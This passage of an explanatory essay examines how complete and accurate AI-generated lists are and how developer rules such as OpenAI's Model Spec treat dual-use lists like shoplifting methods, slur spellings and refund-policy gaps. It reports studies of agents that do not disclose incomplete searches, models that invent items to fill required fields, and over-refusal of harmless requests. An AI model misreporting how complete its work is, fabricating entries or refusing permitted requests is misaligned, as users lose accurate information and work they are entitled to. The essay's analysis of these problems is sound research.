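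The newest of these tests, in *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026), suggests that finding the items is harder than recognizing them. Agents received collections of about 4,700 to 291,000 documents and had to find every document that fit a description, such as every medical paper reporting a certain drug reaction. About 5% of the documents fit. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average F1 of 64%. When the agents had to sort only 100 documents, they scored 93–94%.

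Part of that gap arises because half of the documents in the small test were right answers. Suppose an agent accepts 94% of the right documents and 6% of the wrong ones. Its precision is 94% when half the documents are right, but only 45% when 5% are.

The mix of documents doesn't affect recall in this way, so the drop in recall is better evidence that searching is hard. When the collections grew tenfold, to their full size, recall fell from 80% to 48% for one OpenAI agent and from 84% to 53% for another. These agents read a few documents, wrote rules for filtering the rest, and missed whatever the rules didn't catch.

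### Lists from memory

A model that can't search has to rely on what it learned in training. WideSearch scores can't show how much difference this makes, because Wong and colleagues excluded every question that a model could answer fully from memory.

*Brand Recall and Category Accuracy in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model, on 1,000 brands of business software. When asked about software categories with no brand names in the prompt, the model named 510 of the brands. It named eight of 12 project management brands but only two of 11 in education technology.

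The same model did better when it was given a brand's name and had to choose among five categories. It ranked the right category first for 787 brands, at least 277 of which must have been among the 490 it hadn't named. Random guessing would have gotten only about 98 of those 490 right, so the model probably had information about many of the brands it left out. A user who asks about a particular item may therefore get information missing from the model's list.

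Larger models also leave things out. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 32 models about obscure facts for which sources give two different answers. For example, Mother Teresa's birthday appears as both August 26 and August 27, 1910. The best model gave both answers to 52% of the questions and only one to 45%. Models tended to give the answer that appeared in more documents. A model might leave out the second answer because it seems to be a mistake, which isn't quite the same as forgetting a member of a category.

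The clearest evidence that searching helps comes from OpenRouter, which tested the same model and search engine with different search limits. Claude Opus 5 gave complete answers to 35% of the DeepSearchQA questions it received when limited to one search turn, 58% with up to five turns, and 77% with up to 25.

### Stopping early

In one of OpenRouter's examples, the task was to list the universities that appear in three different rankings. The model listed Harvard and Yale but missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford, though it gave its confidence as only 55%. It missed them because it never searched separately for one of the rankings.

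Agents often don't warn that their lists may be incomplete. In MExAS, the two OpenAI agents did not acknowledge an incomplete search in their final message in 184 of 200 runs, although they had usually read only a small part of the collection. Opus 5.5 said in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete.

*CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in online stores that steer customers toward worse products. In its hardest tasks, the best product was far down the results. All 50 failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages. Agents often said they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so that claim is weak evidence that a list is complete.

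### Repeating items and favoring familiar ones

A list can also look longer than it is because the model has included the same thing under two names. Gupta and colleagues found that research agents commonly fail to detect these duplicates and tend to miss obscure items.

Different models may produce similar lists too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models' answers to open-ended requests and found that the models often gave the same ideas in different words.

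Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this finding is overstated. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and any two answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. They still found some similarity in their own analysis, but changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A user who wants a longer list may therefore do better to ask for unusual items than to repeat the question.

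If models do favor the same items, comparing two lists can make them seem more complete than they are. Suppose two models each list 40 items, and 32 items are on both lists. If the lists were independent, a standard estimate of the total would be 40 × 40/32, or 50. Together the lists contain 48 different items, which would be almost all of them. But if 100 items exist and both models draw only on the 50 best known, the lists will overlap just as much, and the user will have missed 52 items.

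### Inventing items to fill the list

A request for a fixed number of items can push a model to add false ones when it can't produce enough correct ones. *HALoGEN* (2025) includes a test in which models are asked for more items than exist. For example, a prompt might request five planets whose names start with M, when there are only two.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) shows how strong this pressure can be. It tested thirteen models on questions they couldn't answer, such as how people had replied to a viral post when the replies weren't visible. In free text, GPT-5.5 said 98% of the time that it had no reply data. But when the models had to fill in a form with required fields, ten of the thirteen invented an answer every time. Models also invented content for fields that required a minimum number of entries, which resemble a request for "at least 50 methods".

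Length seems to reduce accuracy less than requiring a set number of items does. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that about 94.5% of the facts in a model's 100-word biographies were right, compared with 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. Length alone will therefore probably add a few mistakes to a long list.

Search agents can also pad their answers with doubtful items, which Gupta and colleagues call hedging. In their example, an agent lists both New Hampshire and Vermont as states that border Maine, when only New Hampshire does.

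### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and declined answers.

The rates differ widely between leading models. The firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in its November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

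A 59% rate means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. It therefore got about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly.

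If the same rates applied to lists, they would greatly affect precision. Suppose a user asks for 50 items and the model knows 30. If it fills 59% of the 20 remaining places with wrong guesses and leaves the rest empty, it adds about 12 false items and precision falls to 71%. At a rate of 4%, it adds about one false item and precision stays near 97%.

The rates may well differ for lists, because a model has to answer a single question or openly decline it, but can leave an item off a list without anyone noticing. A model that guesses a lot on questions may therefore still write a short, accurate list. Usman's results suggest that the opposite can happen too, since GPT-5.5 was almost always honest in free text but invented answers on forms. A low rate also doesn't mean high recall. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, 8%, but it may decline most questions.

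### What the mistakes cost attackers and defenders

In the earlier shop example, each of 50 methods works 10% of the time. Suppose 40 of the methods are well known and ten are rare, and a model lists 36 of the well-known ones and two of the rare ones. Its recall is 76% overall but only 20% for the rare methods. If the model also invents 12 methods, the shop owner receives a list of 50 that looks complete.

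If an owner blocks every method on that list, 12 real methods still work, and a thief who knows all 50 has a 72% chance of success. If shops blocked the 40 well-known methods long ago, a thief with only the model's list has two methods that still work and a 19% chance of success, compared with 65% for a thief who knows all ten rare methods. The list therefore gives the owner false assurance and the thief only a little new information.

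An invented item does more harm when the reader can't easily check it. A compliance officer can compare a supposed gap with the text of the refund policy, but a shop owner may spend money guarding against a theft method that doesn't exist, and a thief who tries it may get caught.

Slurs are different because an invented spelling can be as useful as a real one. A researcher would count a spelling the model made up as a mistake, but it may pass a forum's filter because it is new. Precision therefore understates how much such a list could help a banned user.

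### What search tools and teams of agents change

Some systems now divide a long search among several agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that splits a task among agents working at the same time, which makes it up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. In the original WideSearch tests, a team of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 made about 28 searches per task, compared with eight for a single agent, and its F1 on table cells was 62% rather than 58%.

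The difference was much larger in one MExAS task, which asked for every passage that contradicted the statement paired with it. GPT-6.1-Sol, which relied on filtering rules, found 18% of them. Opus 5.5 divided the 290,956 documents into 179 batches for smaller models to read, and found 80%. However, its precision was only 55%, partly because the smaller models marked 5,161 documents as uncertain and Opus accepted them all after looking at 30.

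Thorough searching can be cheap. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a simple program that made a cheap model read every document. Across all the tasks, it found 81% of the right documents for $29, while Opus found 82% for $317. The cheap model's precision was only 44%, but a stronger model could check the documents it selected.

This approach suits a moderator, who could have a cheap model read every post that users have reported and collect the spellings in them. A banned user can search the public posts this way but can't see the ones that moderators removed. The approach suits the compliance officer even better, because a refund policy is short enough for a model to read in full. In MExAS, all the agents had very high recall on the two smallest collections, which were about as long as a model can read at once. But finding gaps in a policy also requires analysis, so a model that reads the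 whole policy may still miss some.

The shop owner depends more on what other people have published. Better search tools will help both the owner and the thief find more of the rare methods on the web. Today's lists cover rare methods poorly, which limits how much they help a thief, but that protection will shrink as agents improve.

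## What do AI developers' rules say about lists, and how do models respond?

A model that can write a long list of shoplifting methods may still decline to, depending on how its developer trained it. The rules on risky information in OpenAI's Model Spec limit how detailed an answer can be, but not how many items it can list.

The rules discussed here are from OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, which the company has since revised. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which may apply to how a model should present an incomplete list. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the largest revision, on October 29, 2026, which reorganized the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates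 Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The older rules are probably still a good guide to OpenAI's approach, although individual examples may have changed.

### The thief and the shop owner

The first draft of the Model Spec already included the example of a shop owner, paired with a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. The model should refuse that user but list some shoplifting methods for the owner.

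The two lists could easily contain the same items. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) rejects an answer to the first user that begins "Here are some effective shoplifting methods" and approves an answer to the second that begins "Some common shoplifting methods to watch for". The difference between "effective" and "common" does help the owner a little, because shops have had the most chance to guard against common methods.

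The 2024 example put no limit on how much detail the owner could have, but by October 2025 OpenAI had ruled out detailed instructions. It had also moved the pair of questions from a rule about complying with the law to one about assuming that users mean well. Mowshowitz had objected to the original placement in an earlier review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, arguing that explaining in general terms how to do something illegal is usually protected speech in the United States.

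OpenAI accepts that a thief could use the owner's list. It calls this "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and says it may act against the user's account. That threat is weak here, because OpenAI would rarely find out that someone had used an answer to shoplift.

Under a more general rule for information with both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without "detailed step-by-step instructions, calculations, or strategic insights" that could increase the risk. Instructions and calculations are forms of depth. "Strategic insights" might also cover a ranking of the methods that staff are least likely to notice. But a model that described 45 methods in a few words each, in no particular order, would apparently follow the rule.

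OpenAI's example about an illegal drug supports the same conclusion. The model may name the drug's chemical components, but it must not give a recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations. It could presumably name every component while refusing to give the quantity of even one.

OpenAI has a rule that depends on the amount of material, but it concerns copyright. In one example, a developer has set up a library assistant to print any book in full, and a user asks for a children's story. The model should decline to give the full text and offer a summary. The amount matters because a complete copy can replace the book. A longer list of shoplifting methods isn't harmful in that way, so OpenAI would need a different reason to limit it.

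### Applying the rules to slurs and refunds

Limiting depth doesn't work for a slur, because a spelling has no detail to leave out. A separate rule forbids hateful content, including slurs, aimed at protected groups, but allows models to refer to such content in critical, analytical or educational contexts. A moderator's request for spellings to block seems to qualify as analytical. None of the examples under the rule involves a word list, though, so a cautious model could comply or refuse.

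In one of the examples, a user asks for "all" the reasons for putting members of a religion in camps, and the model should refuse. It would presumably refuse to give even one such reason, so the example doesn't show that OpenAI objects to completeness.

The moderator is more likely to get help with a list that already exists. OpenAI wants its models to translate, classify or reformat text that a user supplies, even text the models wouldn't write themselves. It reasons that someone who already has the text can do little more harm with a new version, and it mentions content moderation as a legitimate use. However, the model must not add new disallowed material. The moderator could therefore paste in 200 spellings and have the model sort them and remove duplicates, but this exception wouldn't cover a request for 200 more.

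The closest example to the refund policy request is a user who types only "legal insider trading". The model should explain when insiders may lawfully trade their own company's stock, rather than refuse because insider trading is often a crime. By the same reasoning, a model should help someone who asks about gaps in a refund policy, since that question also has innocent readings. It should refuse if the user says the purpose is fraud.

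### Lists of people

OpenAI's privacy rule includes several requests for lists, which raise the question of whether the answer depends on the number of people, the kind of data or the link between facts.

| Request | People covered | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| The phone number and email address of a mayor's office | 1 | Give them |
| The same mayor's personal cell phone number | 1 | Decline |
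| Real estate agents in Plano, Texas | Several | List some, with contact details |
| Everyone who works at a company called Acme, with home addresses, Social Security numbers and more | All | Decline to share the private details and suggest another way to reach the company |
| An alumni directory that the user has uploaded, as a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers | Everyone in the file | Convert it |

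The kind of data explains most of the answers, and the number of people explains very little. The model should withhold one personal phone number from a stranger, but it should convert an alumni directory that might contain thousands because the user already has the data.

Linking facts can also create risk, even without a list. A home address reveals little until someone connects it to a name, but that one connection is enough to let a stranger turn up at the door. A model can prevent this kind of linking, called data association, by withholding a single fact.

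The Acme example comes closest to addressing aggregation risk. One of the unacceptable answers is a plan to collect employees' names from social media, work out their email addresses and look up their homes in public property records. Much of that material is already public, but OpenAI says its models must withhold private information "even if the information is available somewhere online". This is similar to the Supreme Court's reasoning about criminal records scattered among courthouses.

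But the Acme request includes Social Security and credit card numbers, which a model should withhold even for one employee. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have overdetermined answers and so teach little about hard cases. The older Acme example has the same weakness. It would be more informative to compare a request for one Acme employee's work email address with a request for all 5,000. Each address might be harmless alone, but the full set would help a scammer write to the whole staff.

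The real estate example is a limited test of requests for exhaustive lists, because the user asks for "a list" rather than every agent in Plano, and the model names only the agents with the most online presence.

### Do these rules reward lying?

The shop owner gets a list and the self-described thief doesn't, but the thief may be able to get one without falsely claiming to own a shop, just by not stating a purpose. When a user's purpose is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions and help, unless another rule forbids the answer. The model should never ask about the user's purpose in order to decide whether to refuse.

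Under OpenAI's rules, a model should refuse to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who wants help building one, but it should give the formula to a user who asks for the volume without mentioning any such plan. OpenAI's reason for refusing the first user is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan, even though the formula is in any geometry textbook.

OpenAI takes the possibility of lying more seriously in its rule on political persuasion. Its models should not write political persuasion aimed at a particular person, even when a user describes himself and asks the model to change his own mind. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". The two policies are consistent if the harm depends on what a liar would receive. A liar in the political case would get a message tailored to the target, which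 the rule forbids, while a thief who poses as a shop owner gets the names of some methods but no instructions.

A rule's results depend heavily on how it uses the asker's words, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people ask about shoplifting methods, and 50 of them are thieves. Of the 950 honest people, 400 mention a protective purpose. At first, ten of the thieves claim such a purpose and five admit what they are planning. Later, the thieves learn how the model decides, and all of them say whatever will get them an answer.

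| Rule | Honest people who get the list | Thieves who get it at first | Thieves who get it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 950 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuse only people who admit a bad purpose | 950 | 45 | 50 |
| Answer only people who state a protective purpose | 400 | 10 | 50 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule resembles OpenAI's. It stops only a few thieves, but even after they all learn to keep quiet, it does no worse than answering everyone. The third rule works well at first, when thieves are only 2.4% of the people who get the list. Once thieves learn to lie, their share rises to 11%, more than twice what it would be if the model answered everyone, because the rule still turns away honest people who don't explain themselves.

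The best rule depends on how much harm the list could do compared with its benefit. If giving the list to a thief does five times as much harm as giving it to an honest person does good, refusing only those who admit a bad purpose works best at first, then ties with answering everyone once thieves adapt. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, requiring a protective purpose works best at first, but once thieves adapt it becomes the worst of the four rules and refusing everyone becomes the best. Leaving out instructions is one way to keep the harm low enough to justify a generous rule.

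A developer can also check who someone is. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's Daybreak program began offering two tiers of access to approved security defenders in August 2026. They can use OpenAI's models to find and fix software flaws in explicitly authorized work. Such checks make sense for a security company that has contracts to show, but they would be a lot of trouble for a shop owner with one question about theft.

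Some defenders also need far more than a few examples. In 2024, OpenAI gave the example of a security company that wants a model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, so it can train software to detect such emails. Scammers could misuse the same emails. Detection software usually needs many training examples, so a rule that allowed only a few would not give the company enough but would still give a scammer enough to start with.

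Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution advises Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, which lets it consider a list's length. This also makes the result harder to predict, because Claude has to estimate the benefits and harms itself.

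### What tests of refusal measure

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) tests how closely models follow such published rules. Other tests look for over-refusal, usually with harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest and OKTest both include such questions, one of which asks where to shoot a good photo.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used both tests to study why models get such questions wrong. They noticed that the refusals in safety training data usually combine a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They suspected the stock phrase teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of their meaning.

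To check this, they trained four small models on the same material in different forms. Each training set combined 1,024 ordinary questions and answers with 256 safety examples. In some versions they kept both parts of the refusals, and in others they removed the stock phrase or made the explanation name the specific thing the user asked for. The table shows how often two of the models answered harmless questions from XSTest and harmful ones from another test, MaliciousInstruct.

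| Refusals in the training data | Harmless questions answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless questions answered, Mistral-7B | Harmful questions answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful questions answered, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and explanation | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the specific request | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

Removing the stock phrase greatly reduced over-refusal but led to a few more answers to harmful questions. When the phrase came at the end of the refusal instead of the beginning, the Llama model answered 60% of the harmless questions instead of 39%.

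These rates come from small models that had no earlier training in following instructions and that Kim and Kim gave only a little safety training, so they don't describe ChatGPT or Claude. The result is still relevant to lists. A model that has learned to react to alarming words could refuse a moderator's request that contains a slur and the word "every", or a shop owner's request that contains the word "shoplifting". XSTest and OKTest wouldn't reliably reveal this, because a question about blowing up a balloon is plainly harmless once understood, while the shop owner's question could plausibly come from a shop owner or a thief, however well the model understands it.

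In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a moderator's daily work. They gave models harmful passages and asked them to do ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarizing them. They used a model without safety training to write 2,500 passages on ten kinds of harmful subject, and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation software flagged as harmful. They then tested nine models on nine tasks and used the same software to evaluate the responses.

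Qwen3 produced harmful output for an average of 3.9 of the nine tasks per passage, compared with 0.18 for Llama 3. Translation was the riskiest task, producing harmful output 51% of the time on average. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

Chu and colleagues count each harmful output as a failure. They compare the model to a human translator, whose professional code requires refusing texts that could harm the public interest. But OpenAI wants its models to translate text that users supply, so in many translation cases a model that fails the study's test is following the Model Spec. The study's test is closer to the Model Spec on another of the nine tasks, extending the passage, because that means adding new harmful material.

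Suppose the moderator pastes in 500 posts that users have reported and asks a model to translate them or pick out the disguised slurs. The model should do the work according to OpenAI's standard, but Chu and colleagues' standard says it should stop when it reaches the abuse. Training a model to score well on Chu and colleagues' test might therefore make it less useful to her.

None of these studies followed moderators or security staff at work, so they can't show how often models refuse such people or how refusals affect them. Logs of real requests from people whose jobs the researchers had verified would be better evidence than a survey alone, since people probably remember an annoying refusal better than a routine answer.

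### Counting a partial answer

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals that range from a brief denial to a longer response that gives reasons, suggests an alternative or criticizes the request. It adds that open-source tools for detecting refusals perform much worse than proprietary models.

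*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines all or part of the request. Lecturing the user or offering a safer alternative doesn't count unless the model also declines. Kim and Kim are stricter about compliance, classifying partial refusals and overly cautious responses as "pseudo-compliance" rather than genuine compliance.

The choice of standard can greatly change the measured refusal rate for lists. Suppose 100 people ask for 50 shoplifting methods. The model openly refuses 20 people, gives 30 people only five methods without comment, and gives the other 50 people the full number. The refusal rate is 20% by the first standard and could be as high as 50% by the second. The 30 people with short lists may be worse off than the 20 who were refused, because they don't know the model held anything back.

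### An experiment on list length

None of the tests described here changes only the number of items in a request, so they can't show whether models treat a long list as riskier than a short one. A researcher could find out by asking a model for one, five, 50 and "all" items from the same category in otherwise identical requests.

Four categories would be enough to start with: shoplifting methods, spellings of an ordinary insult, gaps in an invented refund policy, and a harmless topic such as types of cheese. Half of the requests would state a protective role and half would give no reason. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions, so with 100 answers to each, the researcher would have to score 3,200 answers per model. If about half of the answers were refusals, the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the experiment would detect only large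 effects. The researcher should also vary the wording, since 100 answers to one sentence mostly show how the model handles that sentence.

If the refund policy had only three gaps, asking for 50 would push the model to invent the rest. The researcher could write a long policy and plant at least 50 gaps in it, which would also give the researcher a known total for measuring coverage.

In the harmless category, where risk plays no part, a model that gives 30 types of cheese when asked for 50 has either run out of items or treated 30 as enough. The same may be true of a model that gives 30 shoplifting methods when asked for 50.

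| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Refusals are as common for one item as for 50 | The model reacts to the topic |
| Refusals rise between five and 50 items, but not for cheese | The model treats breadth as a risk |
| Refusals rise for "all" but not for 50 | The model reacts to the word |
| The rise disappears when the asker states a role | The model gives weight to the stated purpose |
| Lists stop short in every category, including cheese | The model runs out of items or space |

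Besides recording refusals, the researcher should count the distinct correct items in each answer and measure the detail given about each one. If a model tends to write about 1,000 words whatever the request, a list of five methods would average 200 words per method, and a list of 50 would average 20. The longer list might then be less useful to a thief than the shorter one.

The researcher would need to measure usefulness to defenders separately. For the insult, the researcher could build a filter from each answer, test it on real posts, and count the disguised insults it catches and the innocent posts it blocks. For the refund policy, a compliance officer could revise the text with the model's help, and the researcher could count the planted gaps that remained. Shop owners could read the lists of methods without knowing which request each came from, and mark the items they would act on.

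A second round could compare one request for 50 items with ten requests for five items each. If the model refuses the single large request but answers the smaller ones, it is evaluating each answer separately.

### Answers between refusal and compliance

A model can give a response that falls between a complete list and a flat refusal. OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a mistake when the user has a legitimate goal. In one example, someone asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help forge the signature but offer to explain how to appeal the insurer's decision.

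In OpenAI's example of a request for a terrorist group's recruitment pamphlet, the model should refuse to write the pamphlet, but it can describe in general how such pamphlets work, what warning signs to look for and how communities can respond.

The table applies four partial forms of answer to the earlier examples, and shows what the honest asker loses with each.

| Form of answer | Spellings of a slur | Shoplifting methods | Gaps in a refund policy |
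|---|---|---|---|
| Categories instead of items | Unusual substitutions that fit no category | The details staff need to recognize a theft | The location of each gap |
| A pattern that generates or finds items | Spellings outside the pattern | Nearly everything, since theft methods follow no simple formula | Gaps the pattern wasn't designed to find |
| A partial list | The rare spellings | The rare methods | Whichever gaps are missing |
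| A countermeasure beside each item | Very little | Some time, since the list is longer | Very little |

Categories are most useful to someone who can work out the specific methods in them. A moderator who learns that people replace letters with digits can write a filter rule for it, but a shop owner who learns only that some thefts happen at the checkout would still not know what to watch for. Leaving out the specific methods matters less if one measure stops every method in a category.

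A pattern is shorter than a list but not necessarily safer. The pattern described earlier matched 8,192 spellings of one word. A banned user who understands it can produce any of those spellings and see what kind it would miss. OpenAI tells its models to treat disguised disallowed content, such as a coded message, the same as the undisguised content. By that standard, a model that would refuse to list the spellings for someone should probably refuse to give that person the pattern too.

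For the refund policy, a pattern might be a set of questions to ask about each clause, such as whether its deadline conflicts with another. The compliance officer would do more of the work but could reuse the questions after the next revision. A fraudster could also use them on any other shop's policy.

Partial lists are harder to judge because it matters which items the model leaves out. If it left out the rare shoplifting methods because they are the most dangerous, the owner would miss the ones they are least likely to know.

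The model should at least say that the list is partial. OpenAI already has a similar rule for material that a model omits only to comply with local law. The model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. A shop owner who read that a list covered only common methods could ask a trade association about the others. A thief would also learn from the notice that there was more to find, but most thieves could guess that.

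Countermeasures do the most to favor the defender. A thief who reads them learns what a careful shop might do, but not which measures a particular shop uses. They also let the owner act on each line without further research. For the moderator, the countermeasure is a filter rule, which has the same drawbacks as a pattern.

The compliance officer gains the most, because each gap is fixed by rewriting a clause, and only the shop can adopt the new wording. The model could even supply the new policy without mentioning the gaps. Anyone with both versions could still learn about the gaps by comparing them, much as attackers learn about a software flaw from its patch, but by then the old policy would no longer apply. The officer would have more trouble checking the new policy, since a clause can look unnecessary to someone who doesn't know which gap it closes.
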